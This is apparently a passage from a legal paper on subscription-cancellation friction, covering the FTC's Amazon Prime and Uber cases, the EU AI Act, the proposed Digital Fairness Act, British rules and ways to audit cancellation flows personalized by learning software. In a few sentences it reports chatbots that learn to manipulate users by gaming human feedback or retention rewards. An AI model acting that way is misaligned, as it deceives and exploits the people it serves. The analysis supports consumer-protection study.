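The fullest record of how a company makes cancellation difficult comes from the FTC's June 2023 lawsuit over Amazon's paid membership, Prime. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes a cancellation process that Amazon launched in 2016 and called Iliad. People could join Prime with one or two clicks, but canceling took at least six clicks on a computer, over four pages with fifteen options, or eight clicks over eight pages on a phone.

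Clicking "End Membership" only started the cancellation process. On the next page, Amazon invited the member to look back at her "journey with Prime" and to start shopping or watching something. Another page listed cheaper ways to pay. The last page had five options, and only the fifth ended the membership immediately. By then she had seen "Remind Me Later" four times. Most of the other links along the way took her out of the process without ending her membership.

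The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. The district court cited an internal document that gave the project's goal as improving Amazon's "ability to retain members who attempt to cancel". It also cited a 2019 memorandum to a senior executive, which reported that customers struggled with how, where and when to cancel. Other evidence showed that many people who entered Iliad and didn't finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. People who failed to cancel hadn't clicked a button to keep their membership, and some had simply gone to another page.

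The most damaging documents were about how customers joined Prime. According to the FTC, Amazon's designers and researchers persuaded its leaders four times between 2018 and 2021 to try clearer sign-up pages. Each time, subscriptions fell and the leaders had the changes undone. The team that ran Prime, whose results depended largely on subscription numbers, opposed the changes. An internal document called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer", and the main question at one 2018 meeting was how many sign-ups Amazon would give up to prevent it.

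Amazon disputed this account. Several employees testified that few people joined by accident, and the executives said they had worked constantly to improve the pages and didn't consider them deceptive. The company also had studies suggesting that consumers could easily find, understand and complete Iliad, and that other subscription services had similar cancellation processes.

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that ROSCA applied to Prime and that Amazon had broken it by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms. The order of the pages was enough to establish the violation. He adopted Amazon's definition of "simple", "readily understood or performed", and left a jury to decide whether Iliad met it.

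Chun also held that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved against Amazon. They had authority over Prime, and the reports they repeatedly received of customers' problems established knowledge or reckless indifference. The FTC did not need to prove that they intended to defraud anyone. They were not excused because several teams shared control or because others had set up the process before they took charge. Chun left a jury to decide the liability of a third executive, who oversaw about 30,000 people.

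Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. Amazon agreed to a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would fully compensate an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. Lindsay and Ghani paid no money, but accepted restrictions for three years. Amazon must now let people cancel by the method they used to join, through a process that isn't difficult, costly or time-consuming.

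In *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices*, EPIC, a privacy group that had also criticized Prime's design, objects that the settlement doesn't clearly define a simple mechanism for canceling. Other companies know that a six-click cancellation process can lead to a very large settlement, but they have no verdict on whether six clicks is too many.

### If software had assembled the exit

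If Amazon had instead given a bandit algorithm a set of pages and rewarded it for retention, the ruling on billing details would be the same. Much of the evidence on whether leaving was simple would also be the same, since the FTC could still count clicks and measure how many people stayed without using the service.

There would be less evidence of purpose. Chun listed Iliad's goal of retaining members among the reasons a jury might find that the exit wasn't simple, even though simplicity doesn't depend on anyone's goal. The retention reward would partly replace the document stating that goal, because it records the same aim as a number, but it wouldn't show that anyone knew how the system was achieving it.

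The four sign-up experiments would have left the least evidence if a bandit had run them. As the FTC alleged them, they were close to what Gilbert and colleagues call "human-driven" reinforcement learning. A bandit would have shown the clearer page to some customers, recorded fewer subscriptions and gradually stopped showing it. Nobody would have had to decide how many sign-ups to give up, because the reward would already have determined that. The FTC would then have had no decision to attribute to an executive, and its claims for penalties and personal liability would have been weaker.

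Personalization would also have made the results of the company's own studies look better. Under the learned policy in the invented example, about 85 percent of people who click "cancel" leave, but only 26 percent of easily deterred phone viewers, who get the long exit, do. A survey of typical customers would show that most people can leave without trouble. Amazon did personalize the Prime sign-up page, using each customer's earlier dealings with the company and the contents of the shopping cart. The court considered example images of that page. Images can show that an exit is hard, but the FTC would need the assignment logs to find out which customers got it.

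The streaming service might argue that it provides a simple exit, the one-question version that most people see. Amazon similarly argued that ROSCA doesn't require every cancellation method to be simple as long as one is. Chun answered that a company hasn't provided a method unless it has made that method available, and he left the jury to decide whether customers knew about Amazon's alternatives. Any member could use the methods he was considering. The argument is weaker still when the software withholds the simple exit from the woman, since she couldn't use it even if she knew about it.

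Chun also held that a new claim arises each time a company charges someone in violation of ROSCA. Even if a learned policy was harmless at launch, its age would not protect the company, or a manager who inherited the policy, from claims over later charges.

### Uber's exit changes with the calendar

The FTC alleges that Uber makes some subscribers go through more steps than others to cancel Uber One, which costs $9.99 a month and gives discounts on rides and deliveries. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint* (2026), which 21 states and the District of Columbia joined, alleges that cancelling takes at least 12 actions over 7 screens, and that within 48 hours of the billing date it could take as many as 32 actions over 23 screens, after which the subscriber still had to contact customer service.

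For much of that time, the "End membership" button disappeared during those last 48 hours. Some people who got further were looped back to a survey about why they were leaving. Survey answers also determined which screens came next. The calendar and the survey are segment rules, and nothing in this account suggests that software learned who would give up. But the case is evidence that the FTC can challenge a cancellation process that varies between users by describing its shortest and longest versions.

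The FTC alleges that Uber found internally that 85 percent of paying subscribers who wanted to cancel would not have kept Uber One even for $1. If so, a screen offering them a discount was unlikely to persuade many of them, and its main effect was to add a step to cancellation.

Uber tried to have the case dismissed, but in April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of it go ahead (*Order on Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The ROSCA claims survived, including the one about burdensome cancellation, according to Mondaq's *FTC v. Uber*. Courts assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling means only that a cancellation process like the one alleged could break the law. In *The FTC's Weak Case Against Uber One Could Cost Consumers*, Coniglio and Nicastro (2026) approve of the dismissal of a separate claim about free delivery and consider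 the overall case weak.

### The missing click-to-cancel rule

In 2024, the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have made many of these arguments unnecessary. It required leaving to be at least as easy as joining, so a regulator could have checked compliance by comparing the two paths, much as Awakan and colleagues do, without asking who or what had chosen the steps.

In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the rule days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The decision restored the original 1973 rule, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. The 1973 rule covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer refuses, so it doesn't apply to a streaming subscription.

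The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 with a notice asking how people could cancel without "unwarranted obstacles", as quoted in Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026). Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the notice contained no draft rule and asked whether a new one was needed. Comments closed on 13 April. The agency could then propose a rule or do nothing, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). Until it finishes a rule, the standard for cancellation remains the word "simple" in ROSCA.

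### Personalized prices and personalized exits

The FTC's proposed statement on personalized pricing is the federal document that comes closest to addressing personalization. The commissioners voted 2–0 in August 2026 to publish it, and comments closed in September, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. Tsoury (2026), in *The Rules Behind the Retention Offer*, still described it as a proposal in late October. Even a final version would not bind anyone, because the FTC would still have to prove that a company broke an existing law.

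The proposal applies where people reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data. A company that personalizes such a price should disclose that it does so, on what basis, and with what types of data. Otherwise, the FTC reasons, customers don't know to shop elsewhere, correct a mistake in their data or change the behaviour that raised the price, so they can't reasonably avoid the injury. Companies could keep any benefits of personalized pricing without hiding it.

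This could apply to a retention discount. Crowell's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) interprets the proposal as covering individualized discounts, coupons and other incentives as well as list prices. For example, the streaming service might offer the woman a "special price" of $12 and offer someone else $8 because the software predicts that he will otherwise leave. The FTC thinks that telling a customer only that a price is "specially selected" would probably mislead. However, the duty to disclose depends on what people expect, and people who have negotiated with a cable company may already assume that these offers vary.

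The proposal covers prices, not extra screens, but some of its reasoning applies to both. In one of its examples, a food delivery company charges more to people whose data suggest they are less able to leave the house. In another, a ride company charges more to users who haven't installed a competitor's app. Both companies profit from signs that someone is unlikely to go elsewhere, as does a company that uses the learned exit.

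Disclosure would help someone facing six cancellation screens less than it would help a shopper, who can refuse to pay a price after learning that it is personalized. If the woman learned that her exit was longer because she watches on a phone, she would still have to get through it, and it would be absurd for her to change how she watches television in order to cancel it. The more important question for exits is whether a practice can be unfair even when companies fully disclose it, and the FTC has taken no position on that question for personalized pricing.

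The examples also sometimes refer to what data lead a company "to believe" about a customer. When a learned policy sets the price, perhaps no one at the company believes anything about her, but that probably makes no difference. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026) describes an enforcement policy for businesses that use personal data to set prices, and a business does that whether an employee or a program sets the price.

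### State law and fraud

Several states define dark patterns in terms that seem well suited to unplanned designs. California's privacy law covers an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect" of subverting or impairing people's autonomy, decision-making or choice, and Colorado and Connecticut use nearly the same words. Under California's regulations, a company's intent is a factor but isn't decisive. If the company didn't mean to impair choice but knows that its interface does so and leaves it in place, the interface may still be a dark pattern.

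The learned exit would have a good chance of meeting that definition, since it keeps many phone viewers who wanted to leave. But these laws use the term for consent to the collection or use of data, and for requests such as opting out of its sale. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Can't Unsubscribe?* (2021), called California's provisions a start but "very narrow". She also warned that software optimized for clicks might produce designs that were "dark by design", and doubted whether existing law covered the subtler ones. California's definition would apply if the streaming service let a bandit choose how people opt out of data sales, but it doesn't apply to the same six screens when subscribers have to go through them to cancel.

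California's automatic renewal law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to let people cancel online without "further steps that obstruct or delay" the cancellation. Since July 2025, a company that responds to an online cancellation with a discount or another retention offer must also keep a "click to cancel" button or link visible beside the offer. Neither requirement depends on intent. A company could still use a bandit algorithm to select which offer each Californian sees, but it could not make them go through a series of offers before canceling.

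At the other extreme, a subscriber who sues for common-law fraud generally has to prove that the company made a false statement, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant her to rely on it. She must also have relied on it and lost money. A claim based on six accurate screens fails because they contain no false statement. If the sign-up page promised that she could "cancel anytime with one click", the statement was false for her, but whoever wrote it may have known only about the short exit. If that person kept publishing the promise after receiving an audit that showed otherwise, that would suggest they knew it was false or didn't care.

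### Which rules apply before anyone knows

The table applies these rules to the streaming service's learned policy.

| Rule | Before the company knows | After it knows |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, unfairness | Applies if people couldn't reasonably avoid the injury; usually an order to stop | Refunds become easier to obtain |
| FTC Act, deception | Applies if a promise or label misled people | Refunds become easier to obtain |
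| ROSCA | Applies if the long exit isn't simple; refunds available | Civil penalties and managers' personal liability become much more likely |
| California's renewal law | Applies to steps that obstruct or delay | Applies in the same way |
| State privacy definitions of dark patterns | Apply only to choices about data | Apply only to choices about data |
| Proposed pricing statement | Might cover the discounts, not the screens | Might cover the discounts, not the screens |
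| Common-law fraud | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the company keeps making a false statement |

None of the rules that apply from the start to the cancellation process prohibits personalization. ROSCA would treat the woman's six screens the same way if every subscriber got them. A company that shows them to 300 of every 1,000 subscribers therefore breaks the rule less often than one that shows them to everyone, and is harder to catch. The company shows them to the people most likely to give up, which may affect the size of a penalty or a jury's sympathy, but the FTC doesn't have to prove this and ROSCA doesn't require the company to find out.

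## Intent and effect in European Union and British law

A regulator would probably find it easier to challenge the streaming service's six screens under a 2005 European Union consumer directive, which does not mention AI, than under the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

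### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

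The two quoted phrases do not fit together easily. If "purposefully" means that a person chose the technique in order to manipulate people, "or the effect" adds very little, because anyone who sets out to manipulate people already aims to influence their behaviour. The phrase adds more if "purposefully" describes a kind of technique, one that works by bypassing people's judgement, whoever or whatever selected it.

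The European Commission leans towards the second reading in its 2025 guidelines on the banned practices. It includes techniques that objectively aim to undermine people's free choice, and accepts that a system can fall under the ban even if neither its developer nor the company using it meant it to manipulate anyone. A system might learn such techniques from its training data, or by gaming human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. The act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, add that nobody needs to have intended the significant harm. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, however, which could still decide that "purposefully" requires a person to have intended the manipulation.

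The act would treat a learned policy more strictly than an identical one that a manager wrote. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules people have defined. A system that applies the rule "phone viewers get the long exit" isn't AI if a manager wrote the rule, but probably is if a bandit learned it. The company might reply that its bandit is too simple to count, since the Commission excludes some basic prediction tools from the definition.

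The long exit certainly changes decisions, as in the invented example of the phone viewers, but it may not stop people from making an informed decision. A subscriber who gives up because she can't tell how many screens remain lacks information she needs, while one who sees "step 2 of 6" and gives up has that information and is just tired.

The requirement of significant harm is the bigger obstacle. Financial harm counts under the Commission's guidelines, and the relevant factors include how severe it is, how many people suffer it, how long it lasts and whether they can reverse it. The woman loses $10 a month and can stop the loss by trying again. The recitals allow for harm that accumulates over time, but few regulators would use their most serious AI prohibition in a case like hers. A gambling site whose software learned to obstruct people closing their accounts would be a much stronger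 case.

Article 5(1)(b) omits the word "purposefully". It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. This list includes age but not a tendency to give up on cancelling. In Zac and colleagues' experiment, the faint reject button worked better on older people, so a bandit with this button among its options might learn to show it to them.

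The company's knowledge can also matter. Under the guidelines, a system that disadvantages poorer people only because of biased data doesn't automatically exploit them. The company's legal position is weaker if it knows about the pattern, foresees significant harm and doesn't correct it.

In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments to the AI Act that postponed its rules for high-risk systems and added a ban on tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. The amendments did not change the two bans discussed here. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the act "narrow by design", which seems right for cancellation screens.

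### Barriers to leaving in existing consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 deals more directly with leaving a service. Authorities deciding whether a company has behaved aggressively must consider any "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to ending a contract or switching to a competitor. A barrier is only one factor, and the company must also have used harassment, coercion or undue influence likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. A service that holds the woman's card details and controls how she cancels has some power over her, but a court might not regard six polite screens as pressure.

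A regulator could instead use the directive's general clause, which prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort an average consumer's economic behaviour. That behaviour includes deciding to keep a product, so the clause can apply when someone gives up on cancelling. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people may reasonably expect from a trader. A company that lets software determine which customers face a harder cancellation process, and never checks the results, could fall short of that standard without intending harm.

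The Court of Justice has held that an honest mistake can violate the directive. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for his paid period. He timed his cancellation by that date and then received a further bill. The court ruled it irrelevant that the company had misled him unintentionally or that he was the only person affected. The case concerned false information rather than an obstacle to cancelling, but its reasoning would help a regulator if only some subscribers got the long cancellation process.

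Personalization makes it harder to say whose reactions count. The average consumer is reasonably observant and careful, and might well finish all six steps. The Court of Justice softened this standard a little in a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, when it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. The directive also requires authorities to judge a practice directed at a particular group by its effect on the average member of that group. The bandit may have defined such a group by giving the long exit only to phone viewers, and nearly half of the phone viewers who try to cancel are easily deterred.

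The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes an older form of sludge for which intent matters. A company may not demand irrelevant documents from someone claiming on an insurance policy "in order to dissuade" them from exercising their rights. If a bandit algorithm learned to ask some claimants for one more document, the insurer could argue that nobody intended to dissuade them. The regulator would then have to use the general clause.

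Pressure under the directive has already shortened the process for cancelling Amazon Prime. After consumer groups complained, Amazon agreed with the Commission and national authorities in 2022 to let members in the EU cancel in two clicks. The FTC sued over the longer process in the United States a year later. Because Amazon made the change by commitment, without a court ruling, the case doesn't establish how many clicks the directive allows.

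Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is broader. It prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to a recital, dark patterns can do this "either on purpose or in effect". The article also lists, as a subject for Commission guidance, procedures that make a service harder to end than to join.

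However, the article applies only to online platforms, which distribute their users' material to the public, so it doesn't cover a service that streams films it has licensed. It also excludes anything covered by the UCPD or EU data protection law. Since the UCPD covers most dealings between companies and paying customers, the DSA adds little protection for people cancelling a subscription.

Germany has a more specific rule, in force since 2022, that requires companies selling subscriptions online to provide a cancellation button leading directly to a page where the customer confirms. Bergmann (2026) notes in *EU plant Digital Fairness Act* that a second button, for withdrawing from a recent purchase, has been compulsory since June. A company whose bandit inserted a discount page between the cancellation button and the confirmation page would break the 2022 rule, regardless of the discount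 page's effect on retention.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), to replace the UCPD. It would keep the directive's general clause, its rules on aggressive practices and its blacklist, and add rules on dark patterns, unfair personalization, addictive design and contracts. The Commission's reason is that the directive predates personalization and digital subscriptions. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, so none of what follows is law.

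Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from running interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles the DSA's but would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover the streaming service. A regulator would need evidence of the exit's likely effect on consumers, but wouldn't have to settle whether unplanned friction counts as manipulation, because it would be enough that the exit was likely to distort their behaviour materially.

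The proposal also has a new blacklist of ten dark patterns. These include repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions and "deliberately complicated refusal mechanisms", according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups.

The ban on repeated attempts could well apply to the six screens, because clicking "cancel" is a decision and the service responds with an offer to pause, a discount and a better discount. A single offer presumably wouldn't count as repeated. The ban on complicated refusals seems to fit declining an offer better than ending a contract. If authorities had to prove that a company had complicated the process deliberately, a cancellation process learned by a system might escape that ban too, and they would have to use the general prohibition in Article 10.

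The Commission could add patterns to this list itself. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but want it to cover offline practices as well. Quicker updates would be useful for learning systems, because a chatbot rewarded for retention can learn ways of delaying people that nobody thought to list. Each new tactic would still have to be judged under the general prohibition until the Commission added it to the list.

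The proposal's subscription rules address exits more directly. Bergmann reports that people should be able to cancel with a few clicks, get a notice before each automatic renewal and reach a person on request. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*, reports that under Article 20 a free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer got a reminder and actively accepted. Free trials would then end automatically by default, as some newspaper offers did in Miller and colleagues' experiment, and people who forgot to cancel would no longer start paying.

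Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) react separately to the draft in *Digitalregeln*. Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, supports the trial rule but regrets that it covers only free trials. A company could avoid the rule by charging a euro for the first month.

Article 29 is meant to prevent such evasion more generally. As Sibony and colleagues summarize it, the article bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the proposal's chapter on digital fairness. Suppose the streaming service built a two-click exit but let a bandit algorithm decide how many menus each subscriber had to open before reaching it. Those menus would undermine the rule requiring a short exit. Article 29 is harder to apply to the one-euro trial, because a company that charges a euro isn't offering a free trial.

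Any breach of the chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, so authorities wouldn't have to prove that it distorted an average consumer's behaviour. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover in large cross-border cases. In cases that national authorities coordinate, countries would have to allow fines of at least 4 percent of turnover in the member states concerned. The rules would apply twelve months after the regulation entered into force, which the blog considers short for redesigning so many interfaces.

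The proposal could also affect companion apps that try to keep users from leaving. Sibony and colleagues point out that it would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", a term the directive's guidance had already broadened in this direction. Using a chatbot to pressure someone to stay in a conversation could therefore be an unfair practice even if the user wasn't about to pay for anything. Companies would also have to let users turn off certain addictive features, which Bergmann reports include AI companions that simulate closeness.

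It isn't obvious which law would apply to a manipulative interface on an online platform. Busch and colleagues report that the DSA would take precedence over the new regulation where the two overlap. But the DSA excludes practices covered by the UCPD, and the Commission wants references to the UCPD in other laws to become references to the new regulation. A platform might then argue under each law that the other one applies. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks for clarification of how the two laws relate.

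### Vulnerability and the advantage of not looking

The UCPD gives extra protection to groups particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on them. Article 5(3) of the proposal would change the list to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as progress because it recognizes that anyone's personal circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that exhaustion, loneliness or financial pressure can change how people respond to a company, and that companies can infer such states from behaviour.

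For cancellation, her objection is the stronger one. A subscriber whose husband has just died would probably qualify, but someone who gives up at the fourth screen because a child is crying probably wouldn't, and most easily deterred users are likely to be more like the second person. Before the proposal came out, BEUC, which represents European consumer organizations, had asked for a different solution in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It wanted the law's average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project, had asked lawmakers to state explicitly that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence.

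Article 13 would ban personalized pricing based on profiling that is reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that it is dealing with a child or a vulnerable person. Traders wouldn't have to process additional personal data to find out. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that the prohibition is narrower than the headlines suggest.

At the streaming service, this article would concern discounts, not extra screens. Suppose the software learns to offer phone viewers smaller discounts because many of them give up before reaching the better offer, and suppose the law treated easily deterred users as vulnerable. A phone viewer who clicks "cancel" is less than 50 percent likely to be easily deterred, and even a second attempt to cancel raises the chance only to about 71 percent. Neither figure is obviously high enough for reasonable certainty.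 An audit could prove that the policy costs easily deterred people money without making the company certain that any particular viewer is easily deterred.

A company would therefore have a reason not to examine how its software works, and to prefer a vague proxy. If it kept a list of customers who were likely to give up, it would take a greater legal risk than a competitor whose software set similar prices based on each customer's type of device. Under ROSCA, by contrast, American courts can infer the knowledge needed for penalties from the circumstances.

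The threshold has a good purpose, because companies that had to find out who was vulnerable would collect more data about people's health, debts and ages, and some would misuse it. A company that is allowed to avoid collecting more data is not necessarily excused for ignoring what its existing data show. It can also measure how its prices affect people as a group without labelling anyone as vulnerable, so lawmakers could require reasonable certainty about the effects of a pricing policy instead of about the individual customer.

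Article 10 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the company knows. If six screens are likely to distort people's behaviour, a company that has never looked at its bandit's policy is as exposed to liability as one that studies it every week. In this respect, the proposal is stricter about personalized exits than about personalized prices.

### Who objects to the proposal

Most of the public criticism so far concerns addictive design. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that users would have to find and turn off attention-maximizing features themselves. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the new rules could become the next cookie banner.

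Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, called the opt-out approach a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, answered that many consumers want these features and that adults should have a choice. Her answer is more convincing for endless scrolling, which some people enjoy, than for obstacles to cancelling, since hardly anyone who has clicked "cancel" wants to go through more screens.

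A company can also make an off switch hard to reach. If software rewarded for engagement could choose where each user's switch appeared, it could learn to hide the switch from people who would give up looking. Article 29 would presumably forbid that, but someone would first have to notice that the switch appeared in different places for different users.

Two German press publishers' associations called the proposal a "dangerous restriction" of their business models, as epd medien's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports. Einav and colleagues' estimates suggest that inertia brings in a large part of subscription revenue, so a publisher could reasonably worry about paying for journalism without that income. But some of it comes from readers who no longer want the product, and preventing such payments is one purpose of the rules.

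The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, this figure includes the value of lost time, which matters because persistent users lose time but no money. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* supports the proposal.

### Britain's Consumer Duty

Britain's financial regulator judges companies by what they should have foreseen. The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in July 2023, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Their obligations include acting in good faith and avoiding causing foreseeable harm. In its guidance, the FCA uses "sludge" to mean excessive friction that stops people from acting in their own interests. One of its examples of foreseeable harm is a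 customer being unable to cancel an unsuitable product because the process is unclear or hard to navigate.

This standard suits friction that nobody planned, because an insurer can be at fault if a reasonable firm would have seen the risk, even if its own managers never thought about who would get the long exit. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative designs "predictably stem" from business models that depend on engagement. If so, an insurer that rewards software for retention and lets it choose a six-screen exit can't easily claim that the result was unforeseeable. An insurer that tested its policy carefully and still missed the pattern would have a better defence, until its data or customers' complaints revealed the harm.

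Firms under the Consumer Duty must also monitor the outcomes their customers get and find out whether some groups, such as vulnerable customers, do worse than others. The FCA defines vulnerability broadly, to include bereavement, poor health, debt and difficulty with forms or technology. An insurer that never checked which customers got the long cancellation process could break the monitoring rules even if the process turned out to be harmless. Article 13 of the EU proposal imposes no comparable duty on companies.

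Since 2022, the FCA has also barred home and motor insurers from quoting renewing customers more than they would quote an equivalent new customer. The rule applies regardless of what an insurer knows about each customer. It protects people who would never get round to switching, and insurers don't have to identify them.

The Consumer Duty applies only to financial firms, so it doesn't cover a streaming service. Customers can't sue over a breach of the duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

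### Britain's subscription rules

Other companies come under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Its rules on unfair commercial practices took effect in April 2025 and replaced Britain's version of the UCPD. Like the directive, they address onerous barriers to leaving. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a company has broken them and fine it up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Under the act, people can also be vulnerable because of their circumstances, which need not be especially grave. A tired parent would therefore be more likely to qualify than under Article 5(3) of the EU proposal.

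The act's subscription rules are not yet in force. The government planned to introduce them in spring 2026 but postponed them, and they are now expected in spring 2027. Companies will have to send reminders before a trial turns into a paid subscription and at intervals after that. Some renewals will come with a new cooling-off period. These measures could help people who have forgotten a subscription and would never have tried to cancel it.

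For those who do reach it, the act requires a straightforward way to end the contract, with no steps that aren't reasonably necessary. Someone who subscribed online must be able to leave online. The streaming service would therefore have to justify each of its six screens. It could probably defend a final confirmation, and an identity check if there was a real risk of fraud. It would struggle to justify making her answer a survey or turn down two discounts before she could leave. A bandit could still choose which discount to show beside a working cancel button, much as developers can on Apple's cancellation page.

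The company might point out that most of its subscribers cancel after a single question. In a British case, that would be evidence against the company, because if one question is enough for them to cancel, the other screens the woman saw weren't necessary.

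## How personalized friction can be detected and prevented

A regulator can apply these laws to the woman's six screens only after someone notices the screens, and ordinary checks are likely to miss them. The woman sees only her own cancellation process, so she has nothing to compare it with. A journalist who tests the service with a new account also sees only one version, probably the short one, because the account has no abandoned attempts to cancel and the journalist may well be using a laptop.

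Averages also hide the problem. If software gives 2 percent of subscribers a six-step exit and everyone else a one-step exit, the average exit has 1.1 steps.

Checking more accounts improves the chance of finding the harder exit, but only slowly. If 2 percent of users get it, the chance that 100 randomly drawn accounts include none of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With 150 accounts it is about 5 percent. These figures assume the accounts belong to real subscribers. A hundred new accounts on a tester's laptops could all miss the harder exit because they lack the history or the device that triggers it.

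Finding a long exit does not prove that the software targets anyone, because a bandit algorithm might show it to one person in twenty at random just to collect data.

### Matched accounts

A better test changes one fact at a time. The tester keeps two accounts for the same number of months, with the same plan, device and viewing habits. On one, she clicks "cancel" twice and gives up at the second screen each time. On the other, she completes the cancellation both times and rejoins after each. She then clicks "cancel" on both accounts on the same evening and counts the steps each one requires. Rejoining is also a difference between the accounts, so a third account on which she has never tried to cancel is a useful check.

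If past persistence made no difference, the two accounts in a pair would be equally likely to get the longer exit whenever their exits differed. Six differing pairs would then all differ in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Random exploration doesn't spoil this test, because it affects both accounts equally often.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that act on a person's behalf, has a similar design. It includes 96 situations in which a user asks the agent to cancel a subscription, each in three variants that test how the agent copes with different cancellation processes. In the plain variant, the agent only has to go from an account page to a confirmation page. The obstructed variant adds four common retention devices. An auditor would vary the account instead of the cancellation process, to see how the process changes.

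A tester using matched accounts can detect only the effects of differences she thought to create. In the invented example, the software gives the long exit to phone viewers and ignores earlier attempts. Two phone accounts with different histories would both get six screens, so she would find no difference, even though easily deterred users get the long exit far more often. She would also need pairs that differed in device, and more pairs for every other fact the service might use.

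A consumer organization could instead ask members who are about to cancel to record their screens, since their accounts have real histories. But people who volunteer for this may be more persistent than most, so the software might give them a shorter cancellation process.

### What the logs should record

The company can detect personalized friction much more easily than outsiders can. For each click on "cancel", a useful log records which cancellation process the person got, the facts the software used to choose it, the probability of that choice and what the person did next.

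An auditor who knows how likely the software was to show each exit can estimate what would have happened with a different one. Suppose the software gives phone viewers the long exit 95 percent of the time and the short one 5 percent of the time. Of 1,000 phone viewers, about 50 get the short exit, and about 5 of those stay. Each of those 5 had a one-in-twenty chance of getting the short exit, so the auditor counts each as 20 people and estimates that about 100 of the 1,000 would have stayed if everyone had got it. The same method gives about 405 for the long exit, so the extra steps keep about 300 people who would otherwise have left.

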